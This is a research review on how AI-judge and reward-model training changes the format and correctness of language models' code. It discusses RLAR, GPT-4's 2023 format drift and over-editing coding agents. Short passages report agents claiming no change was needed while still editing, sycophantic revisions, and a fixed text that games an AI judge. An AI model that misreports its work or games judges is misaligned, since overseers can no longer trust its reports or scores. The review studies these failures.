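The *RLAR* study is the most useful comparison because it trained the same models with several sources of reward and ran the code they wrote. Feng and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on prompts covering mathematics, translation, general chat and code. The code prompts included 2,585 LeetCode exercises in which the model fills in a function. They tested the models' code by running it on 223 other LeetCode problems and on 974 short Python exercises from MBPP, a benchmark that was not in the training data. GPT-5 graded the chat answers.

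Each model went through seven separate training runs, with these rewards:

- GPT-5 as the judge, scoring each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer
- Skywork-Critic, a much smaller judge
- one of three off-the-shelf reward models: the Llama and Qwen versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, or Seed-X, which specialises in translation
- fixed rules, with unit tests for code, a matching number for mathematics, and reward models for chat and part of the translation score
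- RLAR, the paper's own method, in which an AI agent finds or writes a suitable reward function for each prompt

GPT-5 read the code without running it. Its instructions listed criteria for six kinds of task, none of which was code. The closest were filling in missing text, which was judged on correctness, fit and fluency, and following instructions, which was judged on "alignment with intent" and completeness.

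All the runs used GRPO, a variant of PPO. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only relative scores matter. If GPT-5 gives one answer a 9 and the other seven an 8, the 9 gets the same boost as it would if the others had scored 3. When all eight answers contain equally good code, a one-point bonus for explanation could count as much as the difference between working and broken code. The KL penalty, weighted at only 0.0001, did little to preserve the model's original behavior, although training lasted just 80 steps.

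These are the results for Llama. All columns except the last use a scale of 0 to 100. MATH is a set of competition problems, and length is averaged over all the benchmarks.

| Reward | Chat | LeetCode | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.0 | 11.2 | 41.2 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 153 |
| GPT-5 judge | 71.3 | 7.2 | 45.2 | 72.0 | 43.2 | 203 |
| Skywork-Critic | 65.9 | 10.3 | 45.7 | 44.6 | 48.0 | 107 |
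| Skywork-Reward, Llama version | 60.0 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 47.6 | 147 |
| Skywork-Reward, Qwen version | 65.1 | 11.7 | 36.0 | 16.2 | 46.6 | 134 |
| Seed-X | 58.7 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 42.2 | 90 |
| Fixed rules | 63.9 | 10.3 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 40.0 | 77 |
| RLAR | 67.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 142 |

The GPT-5 run partly resembles a milder version of the Tencent result. The chat score rose from 68.97 to 71.32, answers became a third longer, and the number of LeetCode problems solved fell from 25 to 16. But the number of MBPP problems solved rose from 401 to 440. Putting prose around code should lower both coding scores, unless the harness treated the two tests' answers differently. The paper doesn't describe how its evaluation extracted code from answers. It also doesn't report the length of code answers separately, so the extra text may all be in other tasks.

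Either change in the code scores could be due to chance. If the scores before and after training came from independent samples, a gap as large as the one on LeetCode would occur by chance about 14% of the time, and one as large as the MBPP gap about 7% of the time. Both models attempted the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem could be more decisive, but the paper reports only totals. It also reports only one result for each combination of model and reward.

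Feng and colleagues suggest that rewards without explicit rule-based checks have "blind spots" in tasks with definite answers. They did not determine whether the drop in solved LeetCode problems came from formatting or faulty code.

The Llama version of Skywork-Reward did far more damage. It was the best reward model on RewardBench 2, but after training with it, Llama solved only 76 MBPP problems instead of 401. It still solved 20 LeetCode problems, down from 25. LeetCode problems are generally harder than MBPP's short exercises, so a change in the form of the model's answers seems more likely than a loss of programming ability. For example, Python solutions on LeetCode normally put the function inside a class called `Solution`, while MBPP's tests call the function directly. A model that used the LeetCode layout everywhere would fail MBPP's tests even if its code was otherwise correct. The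 paper doesn't test this explanation, but it reports the same kind of mistake in mathematics.

### One answer format for two mathematics tests

Qwen3-8B was instructed to put four hash signs before its final answer on GSM8K and to put its final answer in a box on MATH. After training with any of the three off-the-shelf reward models, it scored zero on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues read the answers and found that the model was using the box on both benchmarks.

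| Reward | Chat | LeetCode | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.7 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1,064 |
| GPT-5 judge | 78.3 | 21.5 | 18.2 | 92.0 | 56.2 | 1,462 |
| Skywork-Critic | 73.1 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 51.7 | 58.0 | 692 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama version | 71.0 | 7.6 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 845 |
| Skywork-Reward, Qwen version | 73.5 | 15.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 1,192 |
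| Seed-X | 70.8 | 21.1 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 1,136 |
| Fixed rules | 74.6 | 8.5 | 18.9 | 95.3 | 53.8 | 693 |
| RLAR | 74.8 | 23.3 | 19.3 | 93.7 | 59.8 | 986 |

The model is very unlikely to have become worse at arithmetic, because with Seed-X as the reward, its score on the harder MATH problems rose from 19.8 to 72.6 while its GSM8K score fell to zero. Llama's results are similar. With the same three reward models, its GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to between 1.2 and 16.2, but its MATH score fell by less than eight points. The paper reports the check of individual answers only for Qwen, so applying the same explanation to Llama is an inference.

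This is the closest parallel to the HumanEval collapse. In both cases, the prompt specified a format, training with a learned reward led the model to use a different one, and a strict grader failed the answers. Here the habit came from another task in the same training mixture rather than from a preference for explanation. If a reward model gives the boxed answer and the marked answer the same score, the model has no incentive to keep the two formats separate.

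Qwen did not make this mistake when GPT-5 was the judge, and its GSM8K score rose to 92.0. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, and it could compare each answer with a reference. Either advantage might have helped it notice a missing marker. Training with Skywork-Critic as the judge also avoided the collapse, so a judge doesn't have to be as capable as GPT-5 to preserve this format.

Qwen's code also improved with the GPT-5 judge. The model solved 48 LeetCode problems, up from 14, and its MBPP score rose from 14.3 to 18.2. These gains are evidence against a general rule that AI judges damage code, but Qwen's low starting scores make them hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B is newer than Llama 3.1 8B but began 27 points behind it on MBPP. It also nearly tripled its GSM8K score in only 80 training steps. Some of the improvement probably came from finishing its answers and putting them where the grader could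 find them, rather than from new skill. The reward was zero whenever Qwen failed to separate its reasoning from its answer properly, so training directly encouraged better-formed output.

### Unit tests as the reward

Llama's coding scores also fell in the run with fixed rules, which rewarded code only if it passed its unit tests. Its LeetCode score fell slightly, from 25 problems to 23, and its MBPP score fell from 41.2 to 37.4. On MATH, where the run rewarded answers with a matching number, Llama lost 9.8 points, compared with 6.6 under the GPT-5 judge. Unit tests should have prevented the LeetCode loss if AI judgement caused it, and the results don't fit well with the paper's explanation that missing rules caused the losses. Training on a mixture of tasks may have lowered Llama's scores whatever the reward.

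Qwen solved 48 LeetCode problems when trained with GPT-5's judgement, compared with 19 when trained with tests. One possible reason is that tests often gave the model nothing to learn from. If every answer had a 6.3% chance of passing, all eight answers to a prompt would fail about 60% of the time. In practice the figure would be higher, because the successes would be concentrated on easier problems. When all eight answers fail the tests, they get the same reward, so GRPO has no basis for favouring any of them. GPT-5 can still give the nearly correct ones a higher score.

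RLAR had the best overall average for both models and did not lower their code scores. It raised Llama's LeetCode score by one problem and Qwen's by 38. Feng and colleagues credit its ability to write programs that check answers, including scripts for syntax checks and unit tests. They trained versions without this ability and report that scores on GSM8K and LeetCode dropped significantly.

Their usage figures complicate that explanation. During RLAR training, 96.4% of reward-function calls went to reward models and under 4% to rules or standard text metrics. LeetCode exercises made up nearly a quarter of the listed training prompts, so even if every rule-based call had been for code, reward models would have scored most of the code answers. More than half of all calls went to the Llama version of Skywork-Reward, the model that ruined Llama's MBPP score when it was the only source of reward.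 A few rule-based checks may have been enough to prevent the worst behavior, or the variety of rewards may have helped. Without a breakdown of calls by task, it's hard to say how much running the code helped.

With GPT-5 as the judge, Llama lost more than a third of its LeetCode successes while its average over all the benchmarks rose from 37.8 to 39.9, so the average alone could again have hidden the loss.

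### AI feedback that improved code

Other studies found gains on execution tests after training on AI preferences. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues compared five public preference datasets by running DPO on each with the same settings and the same two models, supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, is the closest match to the Tencent data. About 13% of UltraFeedback's prompts involve code.

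| Preference data | Llama: HumanEval | Llama: HumanEval+ | Llama: IFEval | Qwen: HumanEval | Qwen: HumanEval+ | Qwen: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.93 | 43.29 | 72.45 | 72.66 | 55.85 | 68.06 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.59 | 42.49 | 71.59 | 76.05 | 58.01 | 75.74 |
| HelpSteer | 59.15 | 42.93 | 73.93 | 76.27 | 56.02 | 70.16 |
| ORPO | 64.63 | 41.63 | 71.65 | 78.66 | 59.10 | 73.02 |
| TuluDPO | 67.24 | 46.36 | 80.35 | 80.49 | 61.83 | 78.04 |
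| Code-Preference-Pairs | 70.68 | 50.61 | 69.90 | 84.54 | 65.49 | 71.05 |

All five datasets raised HumanEval scores for both models. With UltraFeedback, Llama gained the equivalent of six problems on HumanEval but lost about one on HumanEval+, which has more tests. Its IFEval score dropped by less than a point. Qwen improved on all three benchmarks.

Llama's small loss on HumanEval+ looks more like a correctness problem than a format problem. Prose that stops a program from running would make it fail both the original HumanEval tests and the harder ones in HumanEval+. But the gap between the two scores grew from 14.6 points to 19.1, as it would if more programs passed the original tests and failed the harder ones. This assumes that the harness prepared the answers the same way for both benchmarks.

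The table gives one pass@1 score for each code benchmark, without separate strict and extracted scores, so it might not show whether the models had started adding explanations to their code. The gains are good evidence that preference training on AI labels need not harm programming skill, but weaker evidence that the models would still return only code when asked.

The code-specific dataset had the largest effect on code. In many of its pairs, the two programs do the same thing and the preferred one simply has more comments. A model can learn from these pairs to explain its code without breaking it. The same training lowered Llama's IFEval score by 2.55 points but raised Qwen's by 2.99, so better code didn't consistently come with worse instruction following. Llama's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by almost ten points.

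Djuhera and colleagues also tried to build a better dataset by combining and filtering the five. They kept only pairs with good prompts in which FsfairX, a reward model with a strong preference for bold text, agreed with the original label and scored the preferred answer highly enough. Compared with TuluDPO, the best of the original five, this first mixture raised the average score but slightly lowered both models' scores on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and IFEval. The researchers then added about 17,000 examples, mainly of mathematics and code, and another 3,000 meant to improve instruction-following. With the final mixture, both models did better than with TuluDPO on all three tests, and Llama reached 69.05 on HumanEval and 81.13 on IFEval. Filtering by prompt quality and reward, without regard to task type, had apparently removed examples useful for the skills a code-only prompt requires.

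DPO on a fixed dataset is also a gentler test than the Tencent team's PPO, which kept rewarding the model's latest answers.

Two studies from 2024 applied AI feedback to code. Weyssow and colleagues used DPO to train CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter code model from Meta, on the AI-judged answers in CodeUltraFeedback. The trained model did better both with an AI judge and on HumanEval+. The standard tools for HumanEval+ can remove prose before running an answer, so this gain reflects the code more than the text around it.

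Dutta, Mahinder and colleagues (2024), in *Applying RLAIF for Code Generation with API-usage in Lightweight LLMs*, trained models with fewer than a billion parameters to write code that calls software libraries. They used feedback from GPT-3.5, a judge of the same generation as the one in the Tencent study, to train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then improved the share of programs that ran by 4.5% over fine-tuning alone. A program can run and still give the wrong result, but this measure is similar to the one that collapsed in the Tencent study. The task's format was helpful because answers in the dataset have separate labelled fields for explanation and code, so a model that learned this layout could explain its code without putting prose in the program.

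An earlier experiment with human preferences also had mixed results on code. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic took models already fine-tuned on Python and trained them on human preferences about ordinary conversation. HumanEval scores generally fell for the smaller models and rose for the larger ones. The researchers suggested that the training had made the larger models better at following instructions in general. If so, a habit learned in conversation carried over to code and, in this case, helped.

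### Judged gains and instruction-following

A model can score better with an AI judge and also follow instructions better, but some training methods make a trade-off between the two more likely. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) studied which pairs of answers are most useful to label. They collected answers from 30 open models to each prompt in UltraFeedback and compared nine ways of choosing which two answers to label. In most cases, an AI judge then rated both answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average was labelled as the better one.

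The same 8-billion-parameter model was trained on each dataset and tested on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares its answers with another model's. Before this training, the model scored 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.3% on IFEval. The next table gives the changes in percentage points for four ways of choosing pairs, using either DPO or SimPO. SimPO is a related method that doesn't compare the model with its starting version during training.

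| How the pairs were chosen | DPO: AlpacaEval 2 | DPO: IFEval | SimPO: AlpacaEval 2 | SimPO: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four random answers, with one of the others | +7.2 | −0.1 | +56.8 | −4.2 |
| Two answers predicted to be good (DTS) | +3.7 | +3.4 | +53.6 | −14.7 |
| One predicted good, one predicted bad (DRTS) | +25.9 | +5.0 | +51.4 | −0.5 |
| A large and a small Qwen 3 model (DeltaQwen) | +31.6 | +4.7 | +43.5 | +1.9 |

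The data in the first row follows the method used to build UltraFeedback. Training on it with SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to about 65%, the largest gain of any combination tested, but lowered the IFEval score by 4.2 points. That drop is probably not noise, because SimPO's IFEval scores had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points across five training runs with different random seeds. With DPO, the same data barely changed the IFEval score.

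IFEval scores fell for eight of the nine ways of choosing pairs with SimPO, but for only two with DPO. SimPO has no penalty tied to the starting model, so this fits the view that a weaker constraint lets a judge's preferences change more of the model's behaviour. However, the two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

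DTS had the worst IFEval result in the table with SimPO. It often selects two strong answers, whose average ratings were 4.86 and 4.58. When neither answer has an obvious fault, small differences in style may decide which one wins. The DRTS pairs averaged 4.75 and 1.97, so the judge could more often base its choice on a real difference in quality. But close pairs don't always cause a large loss. MaxMinLCB, another method in the study, also chose similarly strong answers, and with SimPO it changed both scores by only about two points.

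The judge rated instruction-following as one of its four qualities, but evidently that wasn't enough to keep it from getting worse. An answer can lose a point for breaking an instruction and regain it with a higher helpfulness rating. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test code, and many of the constraints in IFEval have nothing to do with programs. Their results make it plausible that a model could score higher with the judge while getting worse at following an instruction like "return only the code", but they didn't measure that.

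### Gains that depend on the judge

The gain in judged helpfulness can disappear when a different model judges the answers. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an evaluation of eight preference-trained models released by the developers of SimPO. All eight started from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and learned from UltraFeedback by different methods. They were tested on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to difficult user requests with those of a reference model. OpenAI had retired the original judge, an earlier version of GPT-4, so the researchers used GPT-4.1.

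| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 6.8 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| With DPO | 19.2 | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| With SimPO | 19.7 | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| With KTO | 16.9 | 10.3 | 0.7 |

Qu and colleagues trained the models scored on AlpacaEval 2 themselves, using the same data. DPO and SimPO almost tripled the score on that benchmark, which is a win rate corrected for answer length. On both versions of Arena-Hard, all eight preference-trained models did worse than the model with only supervised fine-tuning.

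The benchmarks differ in their questions and reference models as well as their judges, so the table alone can't show that the judge caused the reversal. Scoring the same Arena-Hard answers with both the old and new judges would isolate the judge's effect, but the old judge is no longer available. There were also no human ratings to show which result better reflects what people want. Still, a developer who saw only the AlpacaEval 2 column would have been far too confident that preference training had made the model more helpful.

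One reason for such disagreements is that the same AI model often provides the training signal and judges the test. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) describes this problem in its own experiments. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers used in training and rated the candidate answers. It then judged the final AlpacaEval 2 comparison, which pitted the trained model against two sets of answers, one of them GPT-4o's own. A Llama model trained this way gained 13.6 points against GPT-4o. The gain was 8.4 points when Llama 3.1 70B rated the training answers instead and GPT-4o still judged the test.

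The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o gave better training labels or favoured a model trained to suit its preferences. As an example of how far a judged score can depart from helpfulness, the same paper cites a fixed text designed to exploit the judge. Submitted as the answer to every question, it had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.

The chat gains in *RLAR* have the same weakness. GPT-5 wrote many of the reference answers, scored the training answers in one of the runs, and graded the final chat test. Llama's rise from 68.97 to 71.32 is therefore a gain by the standards of a judge also used in its training. A judge from another developer, or human readers, might not have found the answers any better.

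## Format changes in deployed models

Developers often retrain models that people and programs already use, and a small change in the form of a model's answers can break those programs. The best-known example is in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The June version of GPT-4 solved more of the programming problems than the March version, but far fewer of its answers ran as written.

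### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The researchers used the 50 newest problems in LeetCode's "easy" category, because the models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training. Each prompt contained the problem, LeetCode's Python template and an instruction to give only the code. They sent every answer unedited to LeetCode's online judge, which is an ordinary program that runs the code against tests, not an AI judge. An answer counted as "directly executable" if it was valid Python and passed. They also tested the answers after removing any text that wasn't code, so the study has both a strict and an extracted score:

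| Model | Strict score | Extracted score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

In March, GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 26 of 50 problems, and formatting kept none of them from passing. In June, it wrote 35 correct programs, but only five passed as written. The rise from 26 to 35 could be luck, since a gap that large between independent samples would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 26 programs that passed as written to five.

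Before the update, GPT-3.5 was already putting text around correct programs that made them fail. This happened to 12 of its 23 correct programs in March and 23 of 24 in June.

GPT-4's code answers grew by only 20% on average, and most of the added text was not explanation. In the paper's example, the March and June answers are almost the same, but the June answer has a Markdown fence around the code and a few more comments inside it. The comments are harmless, but the fence stops the code from running. Chen, Zaharia and Zou blame these fences for the unrunnable answers, although they don't count fences separately from other added text.

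In another test, they gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 research papers and told it to answer yes or no in square brackets. The March version followed this format 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%, or one answer in 200. The June version still used brackets but capitalized the first letter of its answer. Software that looks for exact text such as "[yes]" would reject nearly all those answers, while software that ignores capitalization would work as before.

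The update that broke the LeetCode answers also repaired at least one format. The researchers tested a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular software framework, on questions that required several facts from Wikipedia. The agent could read the model's replies only if they followed a set pattern. In one case, the March version of GPT-4 found the correct answer but didn't follow the pattern, so the agent returned an error. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June.

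### Whether GPT-4 had become worse

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the paper showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not a loss of capability. Many people had taken it as proof that the model was deteriorating. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities during pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for the largest models. Developers regularly fine-tune models because that is much cheaper, and fine-tuning affects which capabilities a model displays in response to a particular prompt. On code, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study hadn't checked whether the programs inside the answers were correct, so the newer model's "attempt to be more helpful counted against it".

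The revised paper cites the critics' reply and includes scores for the code with the extra text removed. These scores support the critics on code, because the model would not have gone from 52% to 70% if it had lost programming skill.

The two sides also disagreed about a test in which the models had to say whether a number was prime. The original test used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composites of their own, GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version.

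The choice of numbers may explain the difference. The critics left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew its composites at random, so most would be divisible by a small number. The March version could have recognised these easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest. In that case it had some ability that the June version failed to show, though much less than the 84% suggests.

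The two sides largely agreed on the practical consequences. Chen, Zaharia and Zou maintained that ignoring the instruction to give only code was a problem even though the code had improved, and that such a change is hard to detect inside a larger piece of software. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that deployed code "might simply break if the model underneath changes its behavior". OpenAI let developers stay on a dated version of a model for only a few months, so they would eventually have to adapt their software. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor added that slightly different prompts would restore the capability.

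In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving. For this task, the answer depends on how the code is used. Someone copying it out of a chat window would have had 35 working programs in June, up from 26, while a program running the replies as they arrived would have had five.

### Why the study isn't evidence about AI feedback

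OpenAI didn't disclose what it changed between March and June. AI feedback may have played a part, but OpenAI could also have used new human preference labels, added fenced code to its fine-tuning examples, or deliberately taught the model to format code for ChatGPT. The Tencent team compared one model before and after a known training step, whereas the GPT-4 study compared two finished products. The GPT-4 study can therefore show that a format regression reached the public, but not which training method caused it.

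Other results in the study make it unlikely that the cause was a judge that rewarded detail in all answers. GPT-4's answers about prime numbers shrank from an average of 638 characters to about four, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its refusals of sensitive questions also shrank, from a paragraph of reasons to a short apology. Training with such a judge should have made these answers longer.

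A preference for code that displays well would fit the results better. Human raters, an AI judge or the developers could have had that preference, particularly if they looked at the answers in a chat window.

### Chat windows and programs

The same model can serve people through a chat window and software through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send prompts and receive replies. A Markdown fence around the code helps a person reading the reply but not a program that runs it. Both may make the same request, so the model has to infer which kind of answer to give from the rest of the prompt or a separate signal.

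The GPT-4 study gave the model few signs that a program would receive its answer. The researchers used the API with the default system prompt, and apart from the coding template, the only sign was the instruction to give only the code. That instruction should have been enough, but a model trained mostly on chat could easily treat a code fence as part of presenting code properly.

In the May 2024 draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI proposed to make the signal explicit with a setting called `interactive`. The developer's application sets it, so the model doesn't have to guess. The two values call for different behaviour:

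| | `interactive=true` | `interactive=false` |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Inside a fence, even if the answer contains nothing else | Bare, with no backticks |
| Other text | Chatty by default | Only what the request asked for |
| Ambiguous request | Ask a question | Make a reasonable attempt |
| Editing someone's text | May point out other problems | Make the edit without comment |

When a program requests a short piece of code, it might insert the answer directly into a code file. Bare code is then better than fenced code with conversation around it. If a person makes the same request in a chat, the fenced code with conversation is better. A judge that doesn't know which setting applies will therefore mislabel some pairs of answers, however well it understands code.

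The default was `true`, so a developer who overlooked the setting would still get fences unless the prompt ruled them out. OpenAI was still building support for the setting and hadn't yet used the draft in training. But parts of the draft came from instructions OpenAI had already used for human feedback. This makes it more plausible that the fences of June 2023 were intended for chat users, though a document published 11 months later can't prove it.

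Later versions kept the distinction. In its announcement of the February 2025 version, OpenAI listed programmatic use among its basic standards of competence, along with factual accuracy and creativity. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rule about chat and programmatic use was now a guideline, the kind of default that is easiest to override, while avoiding formatting errors ranked higher. When OpenAI summarized the August 2026 update in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it mentioned removing outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models, but no change to output formats.

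A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec as a whole. The Model Spec covers everything from honesty to style, so a good overall result wouldn't show that a model returns bare code when it should.

### Separate places for code and explanation

A more reliable solution is to give code and explanation separate places in the output. With structured outputs, the developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each. The API then restricts what the model can write at each step so that the finished answer fits the schema. For the adding function, the answer might be:

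```
{
  "code": "def add(a, b):\n    return a + b",
  "explanation": "Returns the sum of a and b."
}
```

The developer's program runs the contents of `code` and can show `explanation` to a person or discard it. A model with a strong habit of explaining can do so in `explanation` without breaking anything, and a judge that rewards the explanation doesn't harm the code.

The schema can require `code` to be a string, but it doesn't check that the string is valid Python. If the model writes "Here is a function" or a code fence inside that field, the answer fits the schema and still fails to run. An extra backslash in the conversion to JSON can also break a correct program, as it did in Jadhav and colleagues' tests.

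A model uses a tool call to have the surrounding software perform an action, such as running a program or changing a file, and supplies the necessary content. In the format OpenAI described in 2024, every message can have a recipient. For example, a message addressed to Python might contain only `import this`, a complete one-line program. Text for the user goes in a separate message, which Python never receives.

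Before tool calls, a format instruction had to stop the model from adding the explanations it usually gives in chat whenever a program was going to read the answer. With a tool call, the model can still explain its code, as long as it puts the code inside the call and the explanation outside. Training can reinforce this separation directly, because prose in the code of a tool call causes an immediate error.

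### Coding agents in 2026

As of 2026, much AI-written code comes from coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run commands until they mark a task as finished. Their main output is a patch, which is a set of changes to files.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, provide evidence of how agents' code gets into a project. The researchers, at Microsoft, studied successful runs of GitHub's command-line agent with 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects, they replayed each agent's recorded file-editing calls on the original files. This reproduced the submitted patch exactly in 96.7% of the runs. Almost all the code therefore reached the project through editing calls, so an introduction or summary in the agent's messages could not end up in the program.

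An agent that wrote a stray code fence into a Python file would probably discover it when running the tests. A fence can still cause a failure in software that runs a model's reply directly as code, without a schema, extraction step or tool call.

Agents still write plenty besides the code that solves the task, but they put it where it doesn't stop the program. Goel and colleagues sorted the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified, which they defined as test edits and any other changes the benchmark's tests didn't need. Test files made up 61%, code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. Many of the tests were useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' own tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

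### Agents that keep editing finished code

Unneeded changes to the code itself may be related to unwanted explanation. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, October 2026), a simulated user repeatedly asked an agent to refactor a project (improve the structure of its code without changing what it does) but never said what to change or why.

The researchers chose 50 textbook algorithms in Java and ten highly graded student projects because this code needed little work. They tested five models through two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and made ten requests per project. Only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended without an edit.

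Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. After that, scores for complexity and other common code problems levelled off, while the parts of the programs became more dependent on one another. On the algorithms, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code unchanged after about three turns on average, while the GPT models generally kept editing until at or near the tenth. Before first stopping, the models changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained. On the much longer student projects, they changed 0.5 to 0.9 times the original number of lines.

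A model that stopped once could start editing again. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest on the algorithms but made the most changes afterwards, equal to 6.7 times the original code. Jiang and colleagues also found that, on the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it claimed that no change was needed.

That last figure is hard to interpret. The researchers detected the claims by searching for typical phrases, and across the whole study, 28% of the turns they flagged contained edits. They treated these turns as false alarms when measuring the detector's accuracy, but as contradictions when measuring the models' behaviour. Some may be neither, since a model that makes one last change and then reports that the code needs no more work hasn't contradicted itself.

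The agents were also doing what the user asked, which was to keep refactoring, unlike the Tencent model, which added an explanation that the prompt had forbidden. A good human programmer might have pushed back by the third request, but making another edit wasn't disobedient. The study also didn't check whether the programs still worked afterwards, so it doesn't show anything like the collapse in execution scores.

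Other studies suggest that late edits can damage working code. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured when agents first had a correct patch and when they stopped. In its main settings, the median successful run had 35–60% of its steps after the first correct patch. Most of those steps were checking and exploring, but some later edits broke the fix.

### Competing explanations for over-editing

Jiang and colleagues regard the extra edits as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and cite research that traces sycophancy to preference training. They didn't test this explanation. All five models were finished commercial products, and the study had no versions from before and after preference training to compare.

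A talk abstract published by AI Council, *How Action Bias Breaks Autonomous Software Maintenance*, offers a different explanation. In its benchmark, FixedBench, agents receive reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. Leading models made unnecessary edits in 35–65% of cases. The abstract attributes this to training that rewards agents for producing patches and not for deciding whether a patch is needed. If every training task contains a real bug, an agent that always edits will do well, even when the reward comes entirely from running tests rather than from AI or human ratings.

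How an agent handles complaints also affects how often it changes correct code. In experiments for *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents made an unnecessary edit after 56–80% of user complaints about correct code, depending on the model. Requiring agents to first record which claims about the code they had tested reduced this to 23–50% without retraining. Simply telling one model to stand firm worked badly, because it then left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports on unfinished work.

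Training can also reduce over-editing. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) planted small errors in the solutions to 400 programming problems, so that the smallest possible repair was known. Models often rewrote more than they had to, but reinforcement learning made their repairs more precise without making them less correct. To find out whether AI feedback contributes to over-editing, researchers would have to train one copy of a model with that feedback and one without it, then give both copies code that needs no changes.

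Over-editing may also be less common in ordinary work than these tests suggest. Goel and colleagues removed each block of changed code from successful patches and reran the tests, counting a block as needed if removing it made a test fail. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 88.7% of the blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for human developers. The agents' patches changed more than twice as many lines, but mainly because they included more tests and documentation.

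A stricter check, which also compared how the programs behaved, reversed that order and put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind. This check probably favoured the developers because it used their own patches as the reference. By either measure, agents left some unneeded code in their patches. Most of the unneeded blocks the researchers examined changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Such an edit can pass every test and stay in the project, whereas Python rejects a stray Markdown fence immediately.

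## Training that keeps code runnable

Li and colleagues suggested using AI-written unit tests to determine which code answers are correct, and other researchers have since trained models this way. Some have also combined judges with format checks, given the judge stricter instructions, or repaired a model after a judge's feedback had changed its behavior. None of these studies reported both strict and extracted scores on prompts that forbid explanation, so their designs matter as much as their results.

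### Preferences from tests

In *PLUM*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write tests and a solution for each programming question, then threw out any tests that the solution failed. They kept between 42% and 64% of the tests, depending on where the questions came from. Faulty tests would still be kept if GPT-4 made the same mistake in the solution.

The model in training then wrote 20 answers to each question. Answers that passed every test became preferred examples, and the others became rejected examples. The researchers dropped questions with no passing answer and trained on the rest with DPO or the related method KTO, which learns from individual good and bad answers instead of pairs. With KTO, all six models in the main comparison improved on HumanEval, by 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

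In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) sampled eight answers per problem, extracted the code, and ran it against existing tests from programming sites such as LeetCode. They then paired one passing answer with one failing answer. DPO on about 3,000 such pairs raised the HumanEval score of CodeQwen1.5, a 7-billion-parameter code model, from 82.9% to 87.8%.

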